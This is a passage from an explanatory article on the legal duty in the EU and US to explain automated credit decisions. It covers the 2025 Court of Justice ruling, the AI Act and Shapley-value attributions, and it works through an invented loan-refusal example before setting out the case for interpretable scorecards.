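European law requires more than a list of factors. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the main case, which began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

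The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a customer to an explanation of an automated decision about her. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computing step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer sees.

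The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also covers credit assessments that are only partly automated. Under the directive, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers assessments of creditworthiness but not fraud detection. As adopted in 2024, the Act was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the dates that apply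 to lenders may have changed.

| Duty | What an attribution can supply | What else the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | The scored factors that lowered the score most | Evidence that the list is accurate and omits no principal reason |
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | Which data mattered and by how much, compared with a stated group | A plain account of the procedure, and results for changed data |
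| Consumer Credit Directive | Part of the explanation of the assessment | Human intervention and a way to review the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the model's output | The system's role, including any human judgement and other rules |

The model has to be run again to find its output for changed data. A reader can't conclude from the shortfall of 1.35 for missed payments that the applicant would have been approved with no missed payments, or that having two instead of three would have made no difference.

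An attribution can't show that a decision was right. If a lender recorded another person's missed payments under an applicant's name, a faithful attribution would still list them. Listing them helps the applicant challenge the decision, but only if she also sees the value that the lender recorded.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can learn little from a list of attributions unless they know how it was produced. Sarpong and Commey propose reporting ten items: the model and the output explained, the feature definitions, the baseline or background data, the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, randomisation check results, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. They present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

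The worked example, a credit model explained with TreeSHAP, shows how easy it is to overlook an error. No sampling error is reported because the algorithm is exact, but the background data are a sample of 1,000 rows, and another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions. The checklist could usefully include who chose the settings, since a lender with an interest in the result can choose settings that produce a convenient explanation.

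The following report on the loan refusal covers the most important items. All the data and test results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Raw score of −1.0, equal to a 27% chance of repayment. The pass mark is 0. |
| Model and features | The deployed scoring formula, with income, debt, missed payments (counted up to two) and years at address |
| Method | Marginal Shapley values, calculated exactly for each background row |
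| Background data | 1,000 applicants drawn at random from the past year, with an average score of 1.6. The compliance department fixed this choice before seeing any results. |
| Attributions | Income −1.50, missed payments −1.35, debt +0.25, years at address 0. They sum to −2.6, the gap between −1.0 and 1.6. |
| Treatment of correlation | Income and debt have a correlation of 0.5. Marginal values are used because the notice must list factors actually scored. Conditional values are −1.3 for income, −1.1 for missed payments and −0.1 each for debt and years at address. |
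| Sampling error | New background samples change the gap between income and missed payments by about 0.05 (one standard error). The gap is 0.15. |
| Stability | Income and debt changed at random by up to $500 in 50 copies. The order of the top two factors never changed. |
| Other comparison group | Against applicants just above the pass mark, missed payments rank first (−0.75) and income second (−0.50). |
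| Tests run | The attributions match a hand calculation from the formula. After refitting on shuffled outcomes, the ranking changed in 18 of 20 runs. |
| Changes that would lead to approval | An income of $40,000, or no missed payments |
| Limits | The attributions describe this model only. A retrained model could rank the factors differently, and a higher income might not make the applicant more likely to repay. |

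Sampling error matters even for such a simple model. With 100 background rows instead of 1,000, the standard error would be about 0.16, which is larger than the gap between the top two factors. The lender could still name both as reasons, but it could not say which ranked first.

The applicant needs only the two reasons, the values the lender recorded and the changes that would have led to approval. The rest of the report is for a regulator, an auditor or a colleague who has to reproduce the result.

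### Using an interpretable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that much of this effort is misplaced. She distinguishes explanations added to an opaque model afterwards from models that people can understand by design, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. The lender's formula in the loan example is understandable by design. Anyone who sees it can work out the effect of a higher income without a baseline, a value function or a sampling scheme.

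Rudin's central argument is that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This applies directly to surrogates such as LIME, which approximate the model. It doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong, because they measure each feature's contribution and can do so exactly. But people usually want to know more than contributions, and from a readable formula they can also work out how sensitive a prediction is to each feature and which feature values are enough to guarantee it.

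Rudin disputes the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, for tabular data with meaningful features. When many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one may well be among them. The objection is stronger for photographs and free text, because no short formula over pixels or words is nearly as accurate as a large neural network.

A lender can choose between the two kinds of model for a given dataset by training both and comparing their errors. Suppose a scorecard misjudges 1,220 of 10,000 past applicants and a tree ensemble misjudges 1,200. Using the ensemble would avoid 20 errors but bring all the difficulties of attribution. If the scorecard misjudged 1,500, using it would harm many more applicants than it helped.

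An interpretable model doesn't solve every problem with attributions. When two features are identical in the data, the split of weight between them is still arbitrary. A suppressor variable still gets a weight that readers can misinterpret. A lender still has to choose a comparison group before naming the principal reasons for a refusal, as the two permitted methods show.

A readable model does not guarantee better decisions either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with only a few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Haag notes that most experiments have tested explanations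 added afterwards, so there is little evidence on which approach leads to better decisions.

Interpretable models are therefore most justified where someone has to state accurately how a model reached its result, as when a lender refuses credit. For tabular data, the lender should try a scorecard or a small set of rules first, and use a complex model with attributions only if it is clearly more accurate on new applicants.
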